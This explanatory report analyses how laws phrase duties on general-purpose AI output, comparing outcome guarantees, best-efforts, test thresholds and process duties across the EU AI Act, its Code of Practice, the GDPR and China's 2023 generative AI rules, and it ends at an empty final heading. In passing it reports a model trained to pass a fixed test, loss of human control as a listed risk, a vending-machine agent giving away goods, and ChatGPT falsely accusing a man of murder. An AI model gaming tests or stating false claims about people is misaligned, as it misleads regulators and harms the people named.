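# Outcome guarantees and process duties in rules for general-purpose AI

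## In what ways can a law state a duty about AI output?

A general-purpose model is an AI model that can do many tasks and that other companies can build into many products. The best-known examples are the large language models behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The same model can draft letters, write software and answer questions about a tax return or a child's fever. It computes each answer from patterns it learned in training, so the answers are not written by the company that trains the model or offers it to others (the developer, or "provider" in EU and Chinese law). Since 2023 the European Union, China and several US states have passed laws meant to keep such models from doing harm, and the drafters of each had to decide what to require of developers. A law can require a developer to achieve a result, make an effort, reach a test score or follow a set of procedures.

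### One clause, drafted four ways

A law meant to stop models from giving false medical advice could impose any of four kinds of duty on developers. Under an *outcome guarantee*, a developer breaches its duty whenever the forbidden output or harm occurs, however careful it was. A *best-efforts duty* requires reasonable, effective or state-of-the-art measures to prevent that output or harm, and the developer breaches it only if its effort falls short. A *test threshold* requires the developer to reach a stated score on a stated test. A *process duty* requires steps such as assessing risk, testing, documenting and reporting, whatever the result.

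| Form | Draft clause | What counts as a breach | Who must prove what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome guarantee | "The developer shall ensure that its model gives no false medical advice." | One false answer | The regulator proves that the model gave the answer and that the answer was false |
| Best-efforts duty | "The developer shall take reasonable measures to prevent its model from giving false medical advice." | Measures weaker than a reasonable developer would take | The regulator proves what a reasonable developer would have done and that this one did less, unless the law makes the developer prove its own care |
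| Test threshold | "Before release, the model shall answer at least 90% of the regulator's 1,000 medical questions acceptably." | A score of 899 or lower | The developer submits a score, and the regulator can check the marking or run the test again |
| Process duty | "The developer shall assess the risk of false medical advice, test for it, record the results and report serious incidents." | A missing step | The developer produces its records, and the regulator points to the gap |

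Suppose a parent asks for the dose of a painkiller for a toddler, and the model replies with ten times the safe amount, even though the developer had paid paediatricians to test the model and had installed filters. Under the outcome guarantee, a log of the conversation and a pharmacology textbook are enough to show a breach. Under the best-efforts duty, the wrong answer is not enough, and the two sides must also argue about what rival companies do and whether one more filter was worth its cost. If the model scored 930 out of 1,000 on the official questions, the developer has met the test threshold, and a thousand more such answers to users would not change that. A 90% pass mark allows 100 bad answers in 1,000 and, if the questions resemble what people really ask, 100,000 in every million. The developer also satisfies the process duty if its file is complete and it reports the incident.

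By contrast, a careless developer whose model happens never to make a mistake has broken the process duty and probably the best-efforts duty, but not the other two.

The forms range from pure result to pure procedure, and a word or two can move a clause along that scale. "Shall ensure" is at the result end. Adding "as far as technically feasible" excuses errors that no known technique could have prevented, so the dispute shifts to the state of the art, about which the developer usually knows more than the regulator does. "Effective measures" is ambiguous, since it can mean measures that did work, which restores the guarantee, or measures of a kind that usually works. "Reasonable measures" makes cost and usefulness relevant. A filter that blocks every question about medicines is feasible and effective, but arguably still unreasonable. The test threshold is slightly harder to place because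 it requires a result, but in an examination rather than in use. If the clause has no pass mark and the developer need only run the test and publish the score, it becomes a process duty.

The wording of a clause also does not settle how strict the duty is in practice. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) examines the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) alongside UK financial rules. The GDPR's duties are "ostensibly absolute", and Article 5(2) requires the organisation in charge of the data to demonstrate its own compliance. Authorities have held organisations to that. When an automated scoring system at the Dutch tax authority marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters, the tax authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate, and the Dutch data protection authority dismissed the argument.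 But regulators also publish guidance, and their enforcement policies often state or imply that an organisation that followed it need only correct the failure for the future. Heavy penalties for isolated failures are hard to justify when even a good system of controls can only lower a risk. Reed and colleagues conclude that the real standard is something like "due diligence", stricter than reasonable care but well short of absolute. A clause that reads as an outcome guarantee may therefore operate as a demanding best-efforts duty.

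### Where the distinction comes from

This distinction predates software regulation. French law separates an *obligation de résultat* (obligation of result) from an *obligation de moyens* (obligation of means). A carrier must deliver the parcel, while a doctor must generally provide careful treatment but need not cure the patient. This difference determines who has to prove what. The carrier's customer only has to show that the parcel never arrived, and the carrier is then liable unless it can show an outside cause. A patient has to show that the doctor's treatment was not careful enough.

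UNIDROIT (2016), an intergovernmental institute for harmonising private law, made the same distinction in its model rules for international commercial contracts. Under these rules, a party may have a duty to achieve a specific result or a duty of best efforts, which requires the efforts of "a reasonable person of the same kind in the same circumstances". If a contract is unclear about which duty the parties meant, the next article, reprinted in UNILEX's *Selected Bibliography by Article*, lists factors for deciding: the wording, the price and other terms, the degree of risk normally involved in achieving the result, and the other party's ability to influence performance. Trans-Lex, an online collection of principles of transnational commercial law, notes that businesses deliberately choose a duty of best efforts when success is uncertain at signing.

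Two of those factors point towards a duty of best efforts for a general-purpose model: nobody yet knows how to build one that never errs, and users shape every answer by what they type. But the factors apply only by analogy, because they help to interpret contracts between businesses. A legislature that wants to protect the parent in the example can still put the whole risk on the developer.

The law of compensation for injuries draws a similar distinction. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, while under negligence it pays only if it took less than reasonable care. Economists have long studied how the two rules change a company's precautions. Negligence also depends on whether the company could have foreseen the harm. Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst's argument that many AI errors, perhaps most, are unforeseeable unless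 the system is transparent or explainable. If Selbst is right, a duty of reasonable care could leave many victims with nobody to claim against.

Scholars of regulation classify rules in a third way, by what the rule fixes. A prescriptive rule names the action a firm must take. Performance-based regulation, under the definition used in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), specifies results, as metrics or principles, and leaves the method to the firm. Management-based regulation requires firms to evaluate the risks their business generates and plan how to manage them. The standard account of this type, by Cary Coglianese and David Lazer (2003), includes food safety among its applications. Outcome guarantees and test thresholds are performance-based. Process duties are mostly management-based, but they become more prescriptive as the law spells out each step. The best-efforts duty doesn't fit neatly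 into any of these types and most closely resembles negligence.

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) sorts requirements by how specific they are. A speed limit of 70 miles per hour is a rule, and "drive at a reasonable speed" is a principle. The paper notes that other writers have called principle-based regulation performance-based, outcome-based and management-based, sometimes treating these terms as near synonyms. The distinction matters for AI output because how specific a duty is doesn't depend on whether it requires a result or a procedure. An outcome duty can be as vague as "models shall be safe" or as precise as a 90% pass mark. A process duty can be as vague as "manage the risk of false medical advice" or as precise as "submit these twelve items of information thirty days before release".

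### Duties before release and liability after harm

Lawmakers also choose when a law takes effect. Schuett and colleagues distinguish measures aimed at future conduct, such as a licence, compulsory insurance or a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough), from measures that respond to past conduct, such as fines, compensation claims or an order to withdraw a product. Test thresholds and most process duties can apply before release, since a regulator can ask the company for a score or a risk assessment at that stage. A guarantee about every answer cannot apply before release, because most of the answers it covers do not exist until people use the model.

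Regulatory duties and liability also have different triggers. If the parent in the example mistrusts the answer and calls a pharmacist, the child is unharmed and the family has little to sue for. The developer has still breached an outcome guarantee, and a regulator could fine it. A developer that passed every required test may still face a claim from an injured family, unless the legislature has added a safe harbour. This is a rule that protects a developer from liability, or presumes that it complied, if it meets a stated standard. A statute can also combine a process duty before release with strict liability afterwards, so a developer cannot judge its full legal risk from the form of one clause.

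### Why a model is harder to regulate than a brake or a drug

Legislatures have long imposed outcome duties on dangerous products, and they could treat models the same way. A brake has one job, so an engineer can test it by pressing the pedal at a set speed on a track and measuring the stopping distance. A drug is more complicated, but its regulator approves it for a named condition at a stated dose, based on trials in a particular kind of patient. Doctors do prescribe drugs for other conditions, but the tablet itself doesn't change.

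A general-purpose model has no fixed purpose to measure it against, and its possible inputs are practically unlimited. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁹⁴ different strings of twenty words. Most are nonsense, but a chatbot will respond to nearly any of them. A test of 1,000 medical questions is therefore only a sample, and it is informative only to the extent that its questions resemble what people ask.

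Outputs also vary, because models usually choose their words partly at random. Reed and colleagues describe the precise response as unpredictable and irreproducible. An inspector who follows up the parent's complaint may type in the same question and get the right dose. The problem grows when the model works as an agent, choosing and carrying out the steps towards a goal set by the user. Reed and colleagues borrow the phrase "runtime behavioural drift" for the way an agent's behaviour shifts as its interactions accumulate.

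After a developer trains and releases a model, one or more other companies adapt it for a particular trade, and a business or an individual uses it. The developer knows the model's limitations and known ways of failing but not what customers will do with it. The adapting company, often smaller and less expert, configures it for the setting where the harm will occur. The final user knows that setting best but knows the least about the model. If a pharmacy chain instructs its version of the model to keep every reply under thirty words, and the model then omits the warning about children's doses, it is not obvious which company gave the false medical advice. Reed and colleagues think that putting the whole burden on any single party makes that party responsible for things it neither knows about nor controls. An outcome guarantee addressed to the developer does this, at least for errors that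 others introduce.

### Tests for narrow tools, management for general ones

Coglianese and Crum argue in *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025) that these differences affect what form regulation can take. Regulation works by generalising, they write, so a regulator can set a design standard or a safety test only for a fairly stable class of products that cause known problems for reasons people understand. AI varies too much for that in its uses, construction, training data and harms, and it keeps changing. They would still expect an AI-assisted car brake to pass the ordinary test for any brake. With generative models, even a well-specified performance standard becomes difficult, because the outputs of concern may be too numerous or too hard to define, or an outside regulator may have no practical way to monitor them.

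Coglianese and Crum instead propose management-based regulation, which they call a "leash". A firm would have to document what its system is for, identify how it could fail and whom it could hurt, adopt procedures against those failures, and keep the plan up to date in a cycle of planning, doing, checking and correcting. The law could require adversarial testing, in which people try to make the model misbehave, and could give regulators or outside auditors access to the firm's records. Coglianese and Crum point to pollution and food safety as fields where such rules have reduced harm, but they warn that without continuing oversight firms may merely "go through the motions".

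The argument is persuasive against a single uniform test for "AI safety" but weaker against outcome rules for one well-defined harm. One of the paper's own examples of an ineffective guardrail is a ban on racial variables in AI systems, which fails because a model can pick up the same discrimination from postcodes. That ban is a prescriptive rule about inputs. A performance rule that measured how the system treats different groups might catch the problem. The paper also accepts that targeted rules can be combined with management duties. For example, a regulation might require a chatbot to answer a request for self-harm instructions with details of a crisis hotline.

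Management-based regulation gives the task of managing risk to developers, who have the most information, because regulators lack the knowledge to write good rules. But developers may not know enough to manage the risk well either. Reed and colleagues doubt that they do, at least for autonomous systems, where they call the design of safeguards "largely a matter of informed guesswork".

Schuett and colleagues, writing about the most capable general-purpose systems, set out the case for specific rules, which starts with enforcement. A developer can know in advance whether it complies with one. Checking whether a firm followed a rule is easier and usually cheaper for a regulator than judging whether its conduct fits a principle. Specific rules also formally treat all firms alike, and they leave policymakers, rather than companies, responsible for choosing the right measures. The drawbacks are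 familiar from other industries. Rules go out of date, cover too much or too little, and encourage firms to follow only the letter. Schuett and colleagues cite Volkswagen, whose diesel cars met emissions limits in the test but not on the road. A developer could similarly pass a fixed test of 1,000 medical questions by training its model on the answers.

Schuett and colleagues nevertheless recommend starting with high-level principles for now, under close supervision. The regulator would build up its expertise quickly and move towards rules as good practice emerges. A few duties could be specific from the start, such as the categories of information that developers must report. They favour this approach because the risks are poorly understood, safety practices are immature, and a regulator can more easily judge a company's safeguards than design them. They add that companies' incentives diverge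 from the public interest, but admit that this could support either approach, since a firm that cannot be trusted to interpret a principle may also game a rule. They would favour a more rules-heavy regime if adequate safety measures existed and policymakers could write them down, if people outside the leading companies could innovate on safety about as well as those inside them, and if legal certainty were a main aim. In 2024 they judged that these conditions did not yet hold overall, though they did for some measures.

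The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Both would let a regulator write a hard rule wherever it knows what good behaviour looks like. In the medical example, any formulary lists the maximum dose of a common painkiller, so a legislature could reasonably demand a near-perfect score on such questions. But competent doctors differ on whether a model should reassure a worried parent or send the family to hospital, and the right answer depends on facts the parent may not have typed in. A clause forbidding "false" advice therefore gives the developer and the regulator little guidance in such cases.

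## What does the EU AI Act require of general-purpose models?

For general-purpose models, the European Union's AI Act imposes mostly process duties, plus a few best-efforts duties whose strength depends on words such as "mitigate" and "adequate". A voluntary Code of Practice makes those words more specific, but the developer still decides how much risk is acceptable. The Act contains nothing like the draft clause on false medical advice.

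The Act entered into force in August 2024. Most of it follows the pattern of EU product safety law: it bans a few uses of AI and requires companies to check "high-risk" systems before selling them. Lawmakers added a separate set of rules for general-purpose models later in the negotiations (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*). These rules apply to the model itself, such as the one behind ChatGPT, not to products that other companies build on it, such as a pharmacy's chatbot.

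Article 53 applies to developers of all general-purpose models. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk". This is risk that is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The Act presumes that a model has these advanced capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), though a developer may argue that its model is an exception.

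### Eight duties and their verbs

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change the duties in these two articles. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives the current wording.

| Clause | What the developer must do | Form of duty |
|---|---|---|
| 53(1)(a) | Draw up technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation results, keep it current and supply it on request | Process |
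| 53(1)(b) | Give companies that build on the model the information they need to understand its capabilities and limitations | Process |
| 53(1)(c) | Put in place a policy to comply with EU copyright law | Process |
| 53(1)(d) | Publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content | Process |
| 55(1)(a) | Evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, with protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art" | Process, with a standard of quality |
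| 55(1)(b) | "Assess and mitigate" possible systemic risks at EU level | Process for "assess", best efforts for "mitigate" |
| 55(1)(c) | Track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay" | Process |
| 55(1)(d) | "Ensure an adequate level" of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure | Best efforts, though it begins like a guarantee |

The copyright clause in Article 53 requires a developer to have a policy for complying with copyright law. If its model reproduces a novel, the publisher may have a claim under copyright law, but the output alone does not put the developer in breach of Article 53.

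"Mitigate" is harder to classify. Read literally, the word covers any reduction in a risk, even a trivial one, and the clause sets no level that the developer must reach. Article 56, on codes of practice, helps somewhat, because it requires measures proportionate to the severity and probability of each risk. The most natural reading is therefore a duty to make a proportionate effort.

The cybersecurity clause starts with "ensure", a verb that guarantees an outcome, but then weakens it with "adequate". If thieves copied a model's weights (the numbers produced by training, which are enough to run the model), the theft would be evidence of poor protection but not proof. The regulator would still have to show that the developer's defences were inadequate for the threat.

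The only figure in these rules that concerns a model's power is the threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations used in training, which determines which models Article 55 covers. No clause sets a maximum error rate, a minimum test score or a tolerable probability of disaster. When the model in the earlier example told a parent to give ten times the safe dose of a painkiller, that answer alone did not breach any of the developer's eight duties. The developer might have breached one if it had never tested the model or had failed to report serious harm to the child.

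### How the Code of Practice turns "mitigate" into a decision

Article 56 tasks the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, with encouraging codes of practice that spell out the duties. Thirteen independent experts drafted the code for general-purpose models, with more than 1,400 participants from industry, research, civil society and governments, according to the Commission, which published it in July 2025. Two chapters, on transparency and copyright, cover Article 53. The third, on safety and security (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*), covers Article 55 and contains ten commitments.

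A developer that signs this chapter first writes a safety framework, a document setting out how it will assess and limit severe risks. It must complete the framework at least two weeks before releasing the model and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of completing it.

Next, the developer identifies the risks, which must include four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large groups or powerful decision-makers. The developer also looks for other risks, in areas such as public health and fundamental rights, and decides which of them count as systemic. For each risk, it then writes scenarios of how it could cause harm.

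The analysis that follows combines outside information, tests of the model and an estimate of how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate need not be a number. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which reproduces the full text online, gives "moderate" and "critical" as examples of acceptable scores.

The developer judges the results against criteria in its own framework. For each compulsory risk, it must define measurable tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. It must explain and justify how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable. It must also leave a safety margin, because tests can miss abilities, models can improve after testing and users can get around safeguards.

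Suppose a developer worries that its model could help novices plan a biological attack. It gives harmless stand-in tasks to 100 people who use the model and 100 who use only a search engine. Under its framework, a gap in success rates of up to 20 percentage points is acceptable with the filters it has installed. Thirty-four people succeed with the model and 18 without it, a gap of 16 points. The developer then adds the five-point margin it has set for abilities the trial may have missed, which brings the total to 21 points and exceeds the limit.

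Under the chapter, a signatory may proceed only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise, it must withhold or restrict the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. But a rival that had written 40 points into its own framework could release the same model with the same test results.

By the time it releases a model, the developer sends the AI Office a report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable and what would undermine that conclusion. The report includes the test results and at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The developer doesn't need the AI Office's approval to release the model. It may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim version and the office believes the developer is acting in good faith.

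Some duties continue after release. If the painkiller answer led to serious harm to the child's health, a signatory would have to file a first report within 15 days of learning that its model was involved. The limit is 10 days for a death, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and two for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

### What "state of the art" adds

The phrase "state of the art" appears throughout the chapter, and its glossary defines it as the forefront of research, governance and technology. This is a higher standard than "best practice", which means the methods that developers accept as the best. Otherwise, an industry with lax habits could set its own standard. A signatory must use methods that are at least state of the art to run its tests and to model and estimate each risk. It must also try as hard as a realistic attacker would to draw out the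 model's dangerous abilities.

Because testing must reflect the state of the art, its required quality rises as the science improves. If researchers publish a much better test for cyberattack skills, a developer that keeps using the old one may fall short of the requirement. But even the best known methods may be poor. If researchers have only crude ways to measure whether a model can manipulate millions of people, a crude measurement would be state of the art.

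The demand is also weaker on where the developer sets its limit. Tiers and safety margins need only be "appropriate", which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. The AI Office could argue that a 40-point gap in the trial is too wide to be appropriate, but it would have to rely on the purpose of the chapter because there is no figure to cite.

One provision of the chapter comes close to setting a test threshold. A developer may skip some steps, including outside evaluation, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already on the market. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the old one on tests of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. Any model released before the chapter's publication can serve as the comparison if its developer knows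 it well enough and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

### Developers set their own limits

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act relies heavily on industry governing itself, and that the wide discretion it gives developers could weaken the constraints on AI agents. As the example above shows, the same evidence can lead one company to hold a model back and another to release it, with both following the Code. Competition also gives each developer a reason to choose the more lenient standard.

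CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, accepts that developers decide for themselves how much risk to tolerate, but sees value in making them decide early, because a company that has written down its limits can't quietly relax them when a test goes badly just before a launch. This constraint is real but perhaps weaker than CSET suggests. The chapter allows a developer to update its framework if it records how and why, and doesn't clearly rule out adopting a looser tier shortly before a release. However, the AI Office receives every update, so the developer can't hide the change from it.

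The experts who led the drafting of the chapter issued a statement with the final text. They referred to "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints" but did not discuss self-set limits. They called the chapter the best framework of its kind in the world. Much of the statement covers what the Commission should do next, such as reviewing the chapter about every two years and expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff.

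One of those legal constraints may explain the gap. The Commission maintains that the Code creates no obligations beyond those in the Act. The Act names no level of acceptable risk, so critics could have objected that a code that set one went further than the law. That objection would not have been conclusive, because Article 56 allows codes to include performance indicators "as appropriate". A limit on the chance of a catastrophe is also of little use unless someone can estimate that chance, and the chapter accepts estimates in words because reliable numbers are often unavailable.

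The criticism is strongest for the four compulsory risks, where one company's mistake would harm people who never chose to use its model. Arguably, the public should decide how much of that danger is acceptable. The chapter at least requires each company to write down its decision, which the AI Office can then challenge.

### What signing does, and who has signed

Signing the Code is voluntary, and the duties in Articles 53 and 55 apply whether or not a company signs. A signatory can use its adherence to the Code to demonstrate compliance. The European Commission has also promised to focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they adhere to the Code. A company that opts out of a chapter loses these benefits for that chapter. Developers that don't sign must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance.

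The Code offers only a partial safe harbour, since its opening pages state that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". The Act gives stronger protection to developers that follow a European harmonised standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Those developers are presumed to comply with their duties to the extent that the standard covers them. Developers may rely on codes only until such a standard appears.

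The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and models released before then have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office promised that, for the first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. That leniency ended on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to impose fines.

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Mistral AI and Cohere. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to prove by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list.

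### High-risk systems have to be accurate enough

The Act's rules for high-risk systems come closer to requiring a result. A high-risk system is one the Act singles out because of its use, such as software that helps a university decide whom to admit. Under Article 15, it must "achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently throughout its life. The company that sells it must state the level of accuracy in the instructions for use.

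Article 9 requires the seller to run a continuous risk management process and to reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible" through design. Any remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", and the seller makes that judgement in the first instance. The seller must also test the system before release against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance. This resembles a test threshold, but the seller chooses the metrics and thresholds itself, provided the thresholds suit the system's intended purpose.

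Such rules are workable because the software has an intended purpose. A university can compare the software's rankings with those of experienced admissions staff, and everyone involved can debate whether 94% agreement is enough. There is no such standard for a general-purpose model. If a company builds a general-purpose model into admissions software, Articles 9 and 15 apply to the company that sells the software. The model's developer must give that company information under Article 53, but does not have to promise that the model ranks applicants well.

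Even when a system's purpose is known, its performance may be hard to measure once it acts on its own. Gardhouse and colleagues find accuracy, consistency and robustness ill-suited as measures of an AI agent's performance, although robustness comes closest. In an experiment they describe, Anthropic had Claude run an office vending machine. The agent found suppliers and adjusted its stock, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to employees who asked for them. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, then lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal* and gave away a PlayStation. A vending machine is not a high-risk system, but an agent in a high-risk system would raise the same measurement problem, because a month of connected decisions is hard to express as a percentage of correct answers.

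No company has to meet these duties yet. The EU has postponed them to December 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2028 for others.

### The 2026 change to AI literacy

One article of the Act, Article 4, moved from requiring a result towards requiring a procedure in 2026. It concerns AI literacy, the skills and knowledge that people need to use AI systems sensibly. It applies to companies that supply AI systems and organisations that use them at work, and covers their staff, not the output of a model.

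The original version required these organisations to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. This was already a best-efforts duty, so a clinic that trained its receptionists properly would probably have complied even if one of them still believed everything a chatbot wrote. But the word "sufficient" gave regulators a standard, so they could ask whether the receptionists knew enough to question an implausible dose.

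The new version requires organisations to take measures "to support the development of" AI literacy. It no longer requires a sufficient level of literacy, and an added sentence specifies that organisations don't have to guarantee any particular level in any individual. A clinic could now defend itself by showing that it offered relevant training, and the regulator would have little basis for objecting that the receptionists had learned too little from it. The duty is now much closer to a process duty, although the training must still take account of the staff's knowledge and how the clinic uses AI.

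The legislators gave their reasons in recital 8 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). They concluded from stakeholders' experience that a strict duty to ensure sufficient literacy would not suit every kind of organisation, and cited data showing an extra burden, particularly on smaller companies. The recital describes the old article as an obligation to "ensure" literacy and omits the words "to their best extent". Lawmakers, or the companies that advised them, seem to have worried that a regulator would read a best-efforts duty as a guarantee. The amendment also requires the Commission to publish practical examples, and both the Commission and the member states to support organisations' efforts.

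### False statements and the law on personal data

The Act does not require a general-purpose model's output to be true. Article 50 requires labels on some AI-generated content, but labelled content can still be inaccurate. The law firm Kennedys explains that signatories to the Code's Copyright chapter commit to "appropriate and proportionate" safeguards against infringing copies of protected works in model output, but the Code has no equivalent commitment on false statements.

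The Safety and Security chapter lists a model's tendency to "hallucinate", or state invented facts, among the possible sources of systemic risk. Developers also have to consider false content when they draw up their list of risks. Ordinary errors would be difficult to treat as a systemic risk, however, because such a risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, and weak models also make errors such as giving wrong drug doses.

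The GDPR imposes a duty of accuracy, but only for information about identifiable people. Article 5(1)(d) requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date, which reads like an outcome guarantee. It also requires organisations to take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay, which reads like a demanding best-efforts duty.

In April 2024, the Austrian privacy organisation noyb used this article in a complaint against OpenAI to Austria's regulator, on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could block answers about the person but could not correct the date. A language model has no database field to overwrite, because it produces the date from patterns spread across its weights.

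In March 2025, noyb filed a second complaint in Norway about a far more damaging error. ChatGPT had falsely stated that a Norwegian man had murdered two of his children and gone to prison. The answer gave the man's full name and included details that resembled his real life. Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, reported in October 2026 that Ireland's Data Protection Commission was handling the complaint, 19 months after noyb filed it.

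The case raises two questions that the text of the GDPR does not settle. The first is whether an invented sentence counts as personal data. In Jansen's analysis, that depends on whether the sentence appears factual or fictional. A short story a user requested may fall outside the rule, while an apparently factual answer about a named man is more likely to fall within it. The second is what a "reasonable step" would be for a developer that cannot edit a single fact in its model. Blocking the man's name would stop the false story, but it would also stop every true answer about him and anyone who shares his name.

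## What do China's generative AI rules require of output?

In April 2023, China's internet regulator proposed requiring everything a generative AI service produced to be true, a duty that the EU AI Act does not contain. Three months later, it instead required services to take "effective measures" to improve accuracy. It kept an outright ban on a list of content, much of it political, and a national standard now sets the scores services must reach when tested for that content.

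The Chinese rules apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, not to models as such. They do not cover research or a company's internal use. A "provider" is anyone who offers such a service, including through a programming interface that other companies connect to. The term therefore covers both the developer of a model and a pharmacy chain that runs a public chatbot on it.

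### From "true and accurate" to "effective measures"

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, published the draft on 11 April 2023, while Chinese companies were racing to build rivals to ChatGPT. It issued the final text, the Interim Measures, with six other government bodies in July, and the rules took effect on 15 August. The table compares the English translations of *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023) and *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws.

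| Subject | April 2023 draft | July 2023 Interim Measures | Change in form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of output | Content "shall be true and accurate" (Art. 4) | "Effective measures" to increase accuracy and reliability, based on the type of service (Art. 4(5)) | Outcome guarantee to best efforts |
| Quality of training data | Provider must be able to "ensure" truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity (Art. 7) | "Effective measures" to increase the same qualities (Art. 7(4)) | Outcome guarantee to best efforts |
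| Copyright in training data | No infringing content (Art. 7) | No infringement of others' rights (Art. 7(2)) | Outcome guarantee in both |
| Repeated violations | Filter the content and prevent its repetition within three months, by retraining or similar means (Art. 15) | Promptly stop and remove illegal content, correct the problem by measures such as retraining, and report it (Art. 14) | Deadline and duty to prevent repetition dropped, duty to report added |
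| Discrimination | Measures to prevent it (Art. 4), and no discriminatory content based on a user's race, nationality or sex (Art. 12) | "Effective measures" to prevent it (Art. 4(2)) | Separate outcome guarantee dropped |
| Forbidden content | None of the listed content, including "false information" (Art. 4) | None of the listed content, including "fake and harmful information" (Art. 4(1)) | Outcome guarantee in both, but narrower on falsehood |
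| Responsibility for output | Provider is the producer of the generated content (Art. 5) | Provider is a producer of "online information content" (Art. 9) | Kept, in different words |

Under the draft, a chatbot answer that gave the wrong year for a battle would have breached Article 4 in two ways, because the article required accuracy and banned "false information". Once a user reported the mistake, the developer would have had three months to make sure the model did not repeat it. Under the final text, the developer must take effective measures to improve accuracy but must correct only illegal content.

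Sun and Zeng, in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, describe this as a move from outcome-based to conduct-based obligations. The description fits the clauses on accuracy and training data well, but fits the clause on repeated violations less well because the final version is stricter in some ways. The developer must act "promptly" and report the content to the authorities, and the article still lists retraining among the measures.

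The draft also set fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (up to about US$15,000) for serious violations that no other law covered. The final text sets no fines of its own and refers to the penalties in other laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law. Where those laws set no penalty, it allows warnings, public criticism, orders to correct the violation and, in serious cases, suspension of the service.

### The objections to the draft

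Chinese lawyers and scholars criticized the accuracy clause as technically impossible. Gao Fuping, who directs a data-law research centre at a Shanghai university, said in Yicai Global's *Controlling AIGC Tools Is Impossible for Now* that nobody could yet control generative AI models, because they answer in an "intelligent and random" way. Duan, Cai and Zou (2023), of the law firm Han Kun, wrote in *Highlights of the Draft Measures* that confident nonsense sometimes seemed unavoidable and that too much emphasis on truth would burden providers heavily.

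They also objected to the three-month deadline. A developer often cannot tell which part of the training produced a bad answer, so it may not know what to retrain, and it cannot be sure that retraining will stop the answer from coming back. Filtering out one sentence is easier, but the model can still produce the same claim in other words.

The draft also left "true" undefined. In DigiChina's specialist forum *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?*, Kimball Chen pointed out that a partial answer can mislead as badly as a false one, and that the draft did not say whether truth required completeness. Matt Sheehan noted in the same forum that the requirement made sense for language models but not for AI-generated images. It is unclear, for example, what would make a picture of a dragon accurate.

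Zhang Ping, a law professor at Peking University, called it impractical to expect developers to verify the accuracy of training data, according to China Policy's *juggling inhibition and incentive in AI*. Developers collect much of this data from the open internet, where errors are common. Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, predicted in the DigiChina forum that Chinese teams would struggle to assemble datasets large enough to keep up with foreign rivals.

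Other critics thought the draft held the wrong party responsible. Zan Lingxiao, of a district prosecutor's office, argued that the law should punish people who use AI to spread misinformation rather than require the output itself to be true. Toner objected that a company offering a model through an interface would be responsible for everything, including how its business customers designed their apps. But not everyone wanted looser rules. Fang Binxing, an engineer known as the father of China's Great Firewall, warned that generated content could manipulate users and threaten the state.

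The final wording addresses several of these complaints, but the evidence that they caused the changes is circumstantial. *Comparative analysis of the 'Interim Administrative Provisions'* (Cai and Zhu, 2023) presents the softer clauses as a response to criticism. Sun and Zeng say only that significant changes "appear attributable" to feedback from legal experts and industry, including Baidu, Xiaomi and SenseTime. According to a Carnegie Endowment (2024) study of earlier regulations, most drafting of Chinese AI rules happens in private. The CAC consults outside experts, sometimes more than a hundred for one regulation, and circulates drafts to other ministries before and after the public comment period. Ministries responsible for economic growth may therefore have had as much influence as the critics. The national planning commission and the science ministry were among the bodies that issued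 the final text with the CAC, and that text contains new articles that encourage innovation.

### What stayed absolute

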